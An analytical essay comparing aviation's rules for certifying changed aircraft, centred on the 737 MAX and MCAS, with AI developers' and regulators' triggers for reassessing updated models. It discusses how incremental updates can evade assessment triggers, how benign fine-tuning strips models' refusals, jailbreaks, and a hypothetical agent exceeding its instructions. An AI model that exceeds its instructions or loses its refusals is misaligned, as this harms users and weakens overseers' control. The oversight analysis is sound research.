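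| Thrust or weight | Up more than 45 percent | Yes: thrust up 109 percent, weight up 66 percent |

The unnamed airliner is probably the MAX, since both have electronically controlled spoilers, new flight control functions and modern displays connected to largely separate systems. If so, the MAX would meet only two of the five conditions, even compared with an early 737, and would keep its certificate. A single limit of 45 percent on either thrust or weight would have required a new certificate.

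The committee could fairly reply that much of the old evidence remains useful, because the fuselage still has the same cross-section and the engines are still under the wings. Its proposed test would also require a new certificate for another airliner in the sample, which kept its existing one at the time. That airliner's thrust had risen 91.5 percent and its weight 88.9 percent, and it had an extensively altered airframe and new integrated avionics.

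Much depends on where the committee set the thresholds, which it based partly on the same historical projects. The third condition is also the hardest to judge. The unnamed airliner would have needed a new certificate if regulators had considered its new flight control functions extensive enough.

### How to define a significant change

Most derivatives will never come near the substantial threshold, so the definition of a significant change affects many more projects.

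In 2024 the committee proposed that only a "product level change" could be significant, and defined this as one that affected an aircraft's "key operational and design characteristics" and made it distinct from the baseline. In August 2025 the international regulators objected that the proposal was complex and imprecise. They worried that it would make decisions more subjective and probably lead to fewer changes being classed as significant, which would let manufacturers keep following more of the old rules.

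They also read the definition as requiring a change to affect both operational and design characteristics. The FAA committee said it had not meant this, and combined the two into one list of "product key characteristics", which includes dimensions, weight, system architecture, handling and how the crew interacts with the aircraft. A product-level change is now one that affects any of these, and separate criteria determine whether it is significant.

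The regulators had a similar objection to the committee's treatment of "assumptions used for certification". The 2024 draft suggested that these assumptions remained valid if the manufacturer could reuse or extrapolate its earlier way of showing compliance. The regulators thought this was ambiguous and could exclude changes that ought to count as significant. The committee believed the regulators had confused extrapolating a method with extrapolating data, and suspected that some people were using the assumptions test as a "wild card" to classify almost any change as significant. It still dropped the word "extrapolated". The assumptions are now invalid when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the manufacturer cannot reuse its original way of showing compliance.

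Under another revision, fewer designs may need a new certificate. The FAA's current guidance requires one when "most" of the existing evidence no longer applies. The committee's version requires one when "nearly all" of the compliance data must be established again and the manufacturer can reuse little or none of it. The committee presents this as a clarification, but an aircraft that could reuse a third of its old data would seem to need a new certificate under the current wording and not under the committee's.

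The committee also wants later rule amendments to stop influencing whether a change is significant. The FAA now considers a change together with earlier design changes and "all related revisions to the applicable regulations". The committee would delete the reference to revised regulations, so that significance would depend only on the design.

Suppose two manufacturers make the same change to similar aircraft, one certified to rules from 1985 and the other to rules from 2015. Today, the FAA can consider how much older the first aircraft's rules are. Under the proposal, it would classify both changes the same way. This is more predictable, but the FAA could no longer count the age of the rules as a reason for an update, even though the older aircraft probably has more to gain from one.

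The effect may be modest. The FAA already cannot call a change significant just to apply a valuable newer rule, and later amendments would still apply by default to any change it found significant.

### Exceptions and the public record

The working group suggested abolishing the exception for rules that are impractical to meet, or merging it with the exception for rules that would add little to safety. Boeing had used the impracticality argument to keep the old crew-alerting rule on the MAX.

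The committee wanted to keep the impracticality exception but define it more precisely. A manufacturer could use it if compliance would add technical risk and complexity, or require work beyond the intended change, without a matching gain in safety. The manufacturer would also have to show that the aircraft was adequately safe without full compliance. Applying these criteria would still require judgement, and Boeing could have made much the same case for the MAX under the new wording.

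The exceptions would at least be easier to see. The committee would write "additional design requirements and conditions", like those the FAA attached to the MAX's alerting exception, into the regulation and record them on the aircraft's public data sheet. If a later change removed the feature that justified an exception, the exception would lapse. The committee also recommended a public notice and comment process for such exceptions, which would let pilots' unions and other manufacturers challenge an argument like Boeing's.

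### Repeated checks of the affected areas

A manufacturer can miss a hazard by defining the affected areas too narrowly. In 2024 the FAA committee recommended that manufacturers define these areas in stages, working down from the whole aircraft to individual parts and then back up, and revise them as the design matures.

The 2026 addendum turns this into a procedure. A manufacturer places every component, function and characteristic in one of four categories:

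| Category | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The manufacturer changes it intentionally | New demonstration of compliance |
| Indirectly affected | It stays the same, but the conditions around it change | New demonstration of compliance |
| Undetermined | Nobody yet knows whether those conditions change | Investigate further |
| Unaffected | Its conditions stay the same | The old demonstration remains valid |

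The FAA committee uses the example of an aircraft with a new wing. The wing is directly affected, and the part of the fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because it carries different loads. Whether the rest of the fuselage is affected is undetermined. The manufacturer can fit strain gauges along it and compare the loads in flight with those on the old aircraft. If the loads differ, the manufacturer extends the affected area and measures further away, until it reaches a point where they have not changed.

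An area whose status remains uncertain counts as affected, so the manufacturer cannot exclude an area just by failing to investigate it. It also cannot exclude an area because old test results cover the new conditions. It may submit those results as evidence, but it still has to show compliance again.

For rules that cover the whole aircraft, the manufacturer must also consider effects beyond the physical change. The main example is § 25.1309, on system failures. Replacing one cockpit display may physically change only the display, its bracket and some wiring. But a fault in the new display could mislead the crew or disrupt other systems, so the manufacturer must extend the affected area to include these effects.

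In 2024 the committee had allowed cost to limit this expansion. In one of its examples, the rule on structural fatigue covered all the aircraft's main structural parts, but the committee included only the wing spar in the affected area because going further was "not practical". The regulators objected that this confused what belongs in the affected area with whether compliance is practical, and the committee agreed. A manufacturer would now have to include everything relevant first and then ask the FAA for an exception if compliance was impractical. The result might sometimes be the same, but the FAA would have to make the decision openly.

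### What the reforms would have done about MCAS

MCAS is a difficult case for these proposals because it was a small piece of software that relied on an unchanged sensor. The new test for a substantial change would not have covered it. The FAA committee holds that a change to an aircraft's systems is never substantial by itself, not even a switch from mechanical to fully electronic controls, which is a far larger change than MCAS. The committee found that such projects over the previous 20 years had required further investigation only of the systems, unless the manufacturer had also made other major changes.

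The new definition of a significant change would not have helped much either. The FAA committee recognises that new software can change what an aircraft does without any physical alteration, so MCAS would have counted as a functional change. But Boeing already had to show that MCAS met the rules, and the weakness was in the review of the sensor and the crew.

The committee's first attempt to close this gap would probably have failed. Its 2024 report recommends a completeness check, in which the manufacturer lists what could go wrong with a function, identifies every system that could contribute, and considers whether any of them belong in the affected area. In the report's example, a manufacturer adds winglets and has to adjust the software that keeps the aircraft stable. The manufacturer correctly identifies the air data system as a possible contributor to a loss of control, but then leaves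 it out of the affected area because the winglets do not affect it physically or functionally.

Angle-of-attack vanes supply air data. A manufacturer following this example could have noticed that MCAS depended on the vane and then excluded it for the same reason Boeing did.

The four categories from 2026 have a similar weakness. A component counts as indirectly affected if the conditions around it change. The vane on the MAX could easily have been classed as unaffected, because it still measured the same thing in much the same way, even though the consequences of a false reading had changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had wanted manufacturers to examine "areas affecting a change" for this reason, but the categories do not clearly include those areas.

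The addendum's general definition of an affected area is better. It covers anything whose earlier demonstration of compliance is no longer valid because of the change. Boeing's earlier analysis of the sensor was out of date once a false reading could activate MCAS. The FAA could require a new analysis under this definition, but it would help if the categories were consistent with it.

The extra step for rules that cover the whole aircraft is the proposal most likely to have caught the problems with MCAS. Under § 25.1309, Boeing would have had to consider how MCAS could fail and how a failure would affect the rest of the aircraft, which is hard to do properly without including the sensor. The committee also lists § 25.1302, on equipment that pilots use, among these rules. Boeing had not applied that rule to MCAS, so a reviewer would have had a clear reason to ask about the crew.

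Boeing would also have had to repeat the exercise when it extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, reconsidering which areas the larger stabiliser movements affected. However, the regulators warned that finding a new affected area late in a project can cause severe delays and higher costs. A manufacturer close to certification therefore has a reason to conclude that a change affects no new areas.

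None of these steps would have corrected Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which could still have made a single sensor look acceptable. The reforms also depend on the manufacturer keeping its documents current and sharing them with the FAA.

One of the committee's examples shows how a similar problem might recur. A manufacturer applies in February 2023 to certify a derivative with heavier engines and larger fans. The project runs late, so the FAA requires it to meet more recent rules, including the September 2024 version of § 25.1309. The new engine controls meet that version, but the manufacturer gets an exception for "local adaptation of existing systems", on the grounds that compliance would add little to safety.

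The committee assumes that these adaptations add no new capability. MCAS added one, so it should not qualify. But Boeing's engineers did not think of MCAS as new, and a manufacturer could sincerely describe a similar system in the future as a minor adaptation to suit new engines. The FAA would need to understand the software well enough to dispute that description.

### The MAX 7 and the MAX 10

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. It again issued an amended type certificate, so the MAX 7 is legally another derivative of the 1967 design. The FAA (2026) required several improvements first:

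- updated flight-control software;
- an updated crew-alerting system, to give pilots clearer information and warnings;
- a redesigned engine anti-ice system, to stop the engine inlet from overheating and possibly weakening the structure around it.

The agency said these changes addressed requirements in the 2020 Act and recommendations from the NTSB. It also said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. These were the main areas where investigators had found gaps in the original MAX review. This is the FAA's own account, but it is consistent with the view that the agency can scrutinize an amended certificate closely if it chooses to.

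The approval does not cover the MAX 10, which needs its own. Approval of the MAX 10 starts the timetable for the angle-of-attack and alert improvements that Congress required across the MAX fleet in 2022.

The committee's recommendations do not change the law. The FAA can revise its guidance on affected areas fairly easily, but it must propose a rule and invite public comment before amending § 21.19 or § 21.101. In December 2024 the committee expected a draft of the revised guidance within weeks, yet its July 2026 addendum still proposes amendments to the 2016 version. The addendum also introduces the reference type design with the words "If the FAA proceeds". If the FAA does proceed and accepts the committee's transition period, manufacturers will still have five years after the rule takes effect to apply for derivatives that the new comparison would otherwise rule out.

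## When an AI model counts as new

Each time an AI developer releases a new version of a model, it has to decide how much of its earlier safety evidence still applies. When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, it proposes an answer and the FAA makes the final decision. AI developers make the decision themselves, mostly under rules they wrote.

Some of those rules are in the developers' safety frameworks, and others are in laws and official codes. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

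The table compares the main rules on full assessments. A full assessment is a broad examination of a model's severe risks, unlike the quick automated tests that developers run during training. New York's law is not included because it is not yet in force.

| Rule | What triggers a full assessment | What the new version is compared with | What evidence may carry over | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
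| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A schedule of three to six months, with a separate analysis of any "significantly more capable" model | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public | One analysis may cover several similar models, with reasons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's frameworks | The release of a model that they cover | Fixed levels of dangerous capability | Findings from other released models | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
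| Google DeepMind's framework | A first release, or a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Not specified | The earlier assessment, if neither condition applies | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Market release, or anything that materially undermines the case for an existing model | The developer's last report on the model, or a "safe reference model" | Parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
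| California's SB 53 | No trigger of its own, but a new or "substantially modified" model requires a public report | The existing model | Whatever the developer's own framework allows | The developer, under criteria that it publishes |

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic used to have a numerical test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met this description if either of the following was true:

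- Its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Anthropic had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out the model's abilities.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods, so a developer can raise it through better methods alone. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no good metric for how much fine-tuning improves a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition applied.

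The time limit was originally three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and that the extra time improved them. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. This reason is fair, because a hurried test can miss abilities that a more patient tester would find, but the longer limit also allowed more change between assessments.

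Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these triggers with periodic Risk Reports in February 2026. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers all models publicly available on a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic took the full six months between reports, a model released just after one cut-off date could be public for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it.

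As an exception, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold for "significantly".

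The new system is broader than the old one in some ways. A Risk Report covers every public model, including small updates that would not have reached the fourfold trigger, and it covers safeguards as well as test scores. But the reports follow a fixed schedule, so fast progress between two reports does not bring the next one forward. In the meantime, Anthropic has to publish only the separate analysis, and only if it judges a particular model to be a significant advance.

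### How small steps add up

The effect of a trigger based on the size of a change depends heavily on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison. Suppose that each version has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, that a fourfold increase requires a full assessment, and that the developer has fully assessed the original model.

| Version | Compared with the last release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
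|---|---|---|
| First successor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second successor | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Third successor | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| Fourth successor | 1.5 | 5.06 (full assessment) |

If the developer compares each version with the last release, no version ever reaches the trigger. After ten versions, the model would have about 58 times the original's effective compute, and the developer would still not have to do a full assessment. If the developer instead compares each version with the last fully assessed model, the fourth successor reaches the trigger and, once assessed, becomes the new point of comparison.

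Three versions are still released without a full assessment, the last of them at more than three times the original, and smaller steps would allow more. In general, the *n*th release triggers an assessment, where *n* is the first whole number for which *g*ⁿ is at least 4 and *g* is the growth factor from one version to the next. That would be the eighth release if *g* were 1.2 and the second if *g* were 2.

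Anthropic's former policy compared each new model with the last comprehensively assessed one, so small steps did add up. With a release every two months, the third successor would also have reached the policy's limit of six months of further training before the fourfold trigger applied.

The current exception for large advances is more vulnerable to small steps. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If each release comes with such a system card, the baseline moves forward every time, and steps of 1.5 might never be "significant". This is less serious because each system card would contain a new analysis and the next Risk Report would cover all the models together. But the policy's detailed requirements for contents, review and approval apply to Risk Reports, so a lot would depend on how thorough the system cards were.

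A developer can avoid the problem by naming a fixed model for comparison, much as aviation regulators have proposed with the reference type design. Anthropic once did this for a single risk. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and Opus 4.5 remained the point of comparison after Anthropic released its next model.

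The example also depends on effective compute being a good measure of danger. A model with four times as much effective compute is not four times as dangerous, and a dangerous ability might appear well before the trigger or long after it. The advantage of a numerical trigger is that the developer chooses it before knowing which release an assessment would delay.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on fixed capability thresholds. A series of small improvements cannot cross a fixed threshold unnoticed as long as OpenAI tests each version properly.

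OpenAI therefore has to decide which versions to test. The Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if their capabilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly. OpenAI has to do some testing to find out whether that has happened, so the rule only works if the company first runs a smaller test that can detect such an increase.

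*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change over time, draws attention to a footnote in the second version of the framework, from April 2025. Under this footnote, if a model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, versions that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantises from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This makes sense for quantising, which means storing a model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run, because it is unlikely to give the model new abilities. It is harder to justify for fine-tuning, which developers often use to add abilities.

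In May 2026 OpenAI published another document explaining how it complies with the laws in California and the European Union. This document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Zhu's collection of published frameworks contains no version of the Preparedness Framework after the second.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* requires every covered model to go through automated or otherwise scalable evaluations before release. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it, so the company also considers expert testing and other evidence before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not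 rule this out.

OpenAI also treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or better software around the model may later bring out abilities that the testers missed. A reassuring result from last year may therefore be out of date even if nobody has changed the model since, and it is even weaker evidence about a successor.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model before its first external release, and assesses a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Either condition is enough, so a version with a meaningful new capability is assessed even if its average scores stay the same.

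The wording does not define "meaningful" or "material", or specify which earlier model to use for comparison. Small increases add up, as in the example above, if Google DeepMind measures from the last assessed version, but not if it measures from the previous release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the wording alone which versions will receive a new assessment.

The test also concerns only what a model can do. A new version might be no more capable than the old one but more willing to help with a dangerous request, or more likely to deceive its users. The European rules explicitly cover such changes.

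### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the market. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's safety rules, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

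A developer that signs the code must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market. The assessment has four steps:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. It analyses each risk, using state-of-the-art evaluations and other evidence.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

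The developer does not have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". For example, research into how criminals obtain dangerous materials remains useful after the developer trains the model further, but test results on the model's knowledge of biology might not. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so an old result does not qualify just because it was correct when the developer obtained it.

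The developer has to know what the change affected before it can decide which evidence to keep, just as an aircraft manufacturer has to know which areas of a design are unaffected. This may be hard for an AI model, because further training adjusts weights that the model uses for many different tasks. The code requires the developer to send the AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and any evidence the developer carries over has to support that justification.

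The code also makes it less important whether a release is a new model or an update. Under the code, one model can have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes or connected to different tools. A developer could present a large change as another version of an existing model, but would still have to follow the rules for updating the Model Report.

Those rules are in Measure 7.6. The developer must update the report, and repeat the full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

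- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance as undermining its justification has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through more post-training or more computing power when it answers.
- People are using the model, or building it into other products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
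- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have improved materially.

Only the second of these always involves a change to the model or its tools. An unchanged model can need a new assessment because users have found a new purpose for it or researchers have found a better way to test it. Aviation's Changed Product Rule applies when someone changes the design, so a new use or a better test does not trigger it by itself, although the FAA can act separately on unsafe aircraft.

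If the developer changes a model deliberately and the change is large enough to require an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after discovering the problem. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
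- it will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every risk that the developer has identified.

This deals with small steps fairly well. In the earlier example, the developer might reasonably decide that the first 1.5-fold increase did not undermine its justification. But until the developer updates that justification, each later version has to fit the same argument, which becomes harder to defend as the versions improve. The six-month deadline then limits how long the developer can keep deciding that nothing material has happened. A developer that treats each release as a new model has to assess it before release anyway.

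### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code spares developers some of the work if a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. The developer compares it with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for less work on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

An earlier model must meet three conditions to serve as the reference. First, it must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report, unless the model was already on the market when the Commission published the code in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. Third, there must be no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

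Under Appendix 2.2, a new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may also disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
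- The developer knows of no differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference. In return, the code lifts the following duties:

| Duty | When the developer is excused |
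|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model for a risk | The model qualifies for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access to the model after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months | The model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where one would otherwise be necessary | The model qualifies |
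| Publish a summary of the safety framework, where one would otherwise be necessary | All of the developer's models qualify |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and report to the AI Office before release. The report must explain how both models meet their conditions, and the developer must update it if something materially undermines that justification. But the status removes most of the outside scrutiny, and independent evaluators might never see the model.

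Few flagship models will meet the condition on benchmark scores, because developers usually release a new flagship to do better than the last one. The provision is more useful for smaller and cheaper models, or for updates that change a model's style without improving its abilities. Reducing testing in these cases seems sensible, because a model that can do no more than a well-examined predecessor is less likely to create a new danger than a more capable one.

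A change in how the model behaves is easier to miss. The developer has to measure abilities with benchmarks, but for tendencies and safeguards the third condition covers only differences that the developer knows of or has some other reason to suspect. Suppose a round of fine-tuning leaves a model's biology scores unchanged but makes it easier to talk out of its refusals. If the developer has not tested for this, it may sincerely report that it knows of no relevant difference, and it then no longer has to invite the outside evaluators who might have found the problem.

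The date in the first condition grandfathers in older models, so a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment. The effect is limited, because a new model must score no higher than the old one, and old models fall behind quickly. Few developers will want to release a model in 2027 that is no better than one from early 2025, except perhaps as a very cheap product.

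A developer might also try to use one similarly safe model as the reference for the next, allowing itself a minor increase each time. The code does not explicitly forbid this, but it requires a reference from after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere it describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. The better reading is therefore that a developer must use a fully assessed model as the reference, which stops the minor increases from adding up.

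If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious risk in it, the models that relied on it do not lose theirs at once. The developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped. Six months is a long time if the other models carry the same risk. The developer still has a general duty to act on unacceptable risks, but it would first have to recognise that the other models shared the problem.

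### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the report, a large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

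The law does not define a substantial modification, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. A developer could, for example, count only models from a new pre-training run. Much of the gain in recent models' capabilities comes from post-training, so this criterion would leave out some important updates. The law does not obviously prevent this, although the developer would have to publish the criterion and defend it in public.

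California adds up successive changes only to determine whether its law covers a model. The law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stay below the limit by splitting a long training process into several versions. Once the law covers a model, the developer's own criteria determine which updates need a report.

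New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. State lawmakers have amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it will probably leave the same decision to developers.

Relying on the developers' own documents gives these laws some force, though a vague document is harder to violate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

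### Who makes the decision

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. They found that most developers used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

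These scores describe what the companies wrote down, which may be less than what they do. Several developers have also revised their frameworks since. But outsiders have to rely on the written rules to predict whether a particular update will receive a full assessment, and most of those rules don't help much.

Anthropic at least names the people responsible. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and leaves out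 important information.

So the chief executive, who has commercial reasons to release a model quickly, also has the final say on whether the evidence for it is good enough. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict of interest, but they acted for the FAA, which could take back any decision it had delegated to them.

The EU's code goes further in separating these roles. It requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks. A company satisfies this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent an interim version. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

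### How the triggers themselves change

A developer that sets its own trigger can also change it. To examine how often developers tell the public about such changes, Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions.

A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, how much the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer had published an explanation. These contained 392 material changes:

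| What the developer's explanation revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36 percent |
| The commitment or its general subject, but not what had happened to it | 134 | 34 percent |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30 percent |

Under a lenient standard, Zhu counts only the last group as silent. Under a strict standard, the last two groups both count as silent, for a total of 64 percent. The remaining four pairs all came from xAI, which had published no explanation of its revisions.

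Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of these changes weakened, removed or moved the commitment. On the strict standard, 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. The difference almost disappears on the lenient standard. Developers were about as likely to omit any mention of a strengthened commitment as of a weakened one, but they were more often vague when they did mention a weakened one.

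AI models did much of the classification, which is the study's main limitation. A model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude did all the reliability checks. The only human coder was Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and decided the disputed cases. For two of the Claude models, agreement with the final classification of what developers had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, so a coder from another developer would have been a useful check.

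The 64 percent figure is the more dependable of the two. It was 67 percent before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient figure fell from 53 percent to 30. The line between a vague announcement and none at all is evidently hard to draw, but the finding that developers don't clearly explain most of their changes doesn't depend on where it is.

Anthropic's fourfold trigger is one of the vague cases. The company's announcement of version 3.0 described the new schedule of Risk Reports but did not say that it had dropped the trigger. Zhu at first classified this as a silent removal, but after further review treated the schedule as a weaker replacement for the trigger and the change as partly announced. Readers need to place little trust in the AI coders to accept this finding, since anyone can compare the two versions and the announcement.

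Other developers have also removed numbers from their criteria. The South Korean company Naver used to promise an early assessment if a model's performance had increased sixfold, and it said in its press release that it had replaced this criterion. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its description of how much AI would have to speed up AI research to reach a threshold, and said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI's list of twelve changes to the Preparedness Framework did not mention the new footnote on fine-tuned and distilled models.

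A developer may have good reasons to drop a numerical threshold. Effective compute is hard to measure, and the developer may learn that it does not predict dangerous abilities very well. But readers cannot ask for those reasons if they do not know that the threshold was dropped.

The law already requires developers to give some explanation when they change their frameworks. California gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the revised framework and a justification. The EU's code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, and the developer must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. A general summary can meet either requirement, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

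One way to come close to this is to publish a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic does this for most of its revisions, but did not for version 3.0. Its April 2026 redline for version 3.1 shows that Anthropic changed which models it compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover the internal model. The company's written summaries described two clarifications and some smaller edits "for style and clarity", but did not mention this change. The redline did not explain whether the new comparison was stricter or looser than the old one.

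## Whether small model updates carry small risks

Rules that give small updates a lighter review assume that a small change to a model changes its dangers only slightly. "Small" might mean a little extra training, a minor step in the version number or a slight rise in test scores.

The assumption that small updates carry small risks is more plausible for what a model can do than for how it behaves. Helping someone build a biological weapon takes a great deal of knowledge, and a short round of fine-tuning is unlikely to add much of it. But a model may already have this knowledge and refuse to share it only because of its post-training. A little more training can undo that refusal without adding any new knowledge.

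### Why narrow training has wide effects

When a developer fine-tunes a model on medical questions, training adjusts whichever weights make the desired answers more likely. Many of those weights also affect how the model answers questions on other subjects, or whether it refuses a request. A developer who tests only the medical answers will not see what else has changed.

Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them. Few weights are trained this way, but the adapter is normally active whatever the user asks, so it can still affect behaviour in every area.

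In long tasks, even a slight change in behaviour can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent makes 100 decisions per task and has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding its instructions at each one. It will do so at least once in about 10 percent of tasks. If an update raises the chance per decision to 0.5 percent, the share of tasks with a violation rises to 39 percent. A developer who tested 100 single decisions by the updated model would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no violation, so a quick check can miss a change that users would notice.

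### What fine-tuning experiments found

The best-known early experiment is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, then tested the models on hundreds of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

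The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on two popular sets of harmless, everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about 5 percent to more than 30 percent, and Llama 2's rose from under 1 percent to between 16 and 19 percent. This result is more relevant to ordinary updates because nobody was trying to make the models less safe.

Those models are now very old, and a developer preparing its own update would usually include safety training, which the researchers found reduced the damage but did not fully prevent it. But the finding is still current. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, cites it as evidence that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety. According to research cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the loss of safety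 can also be greater for some kinds of harmful request than for others. Safety training can have side effects too. In one study cited in the same paper, it made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but less robust on classification tasks.

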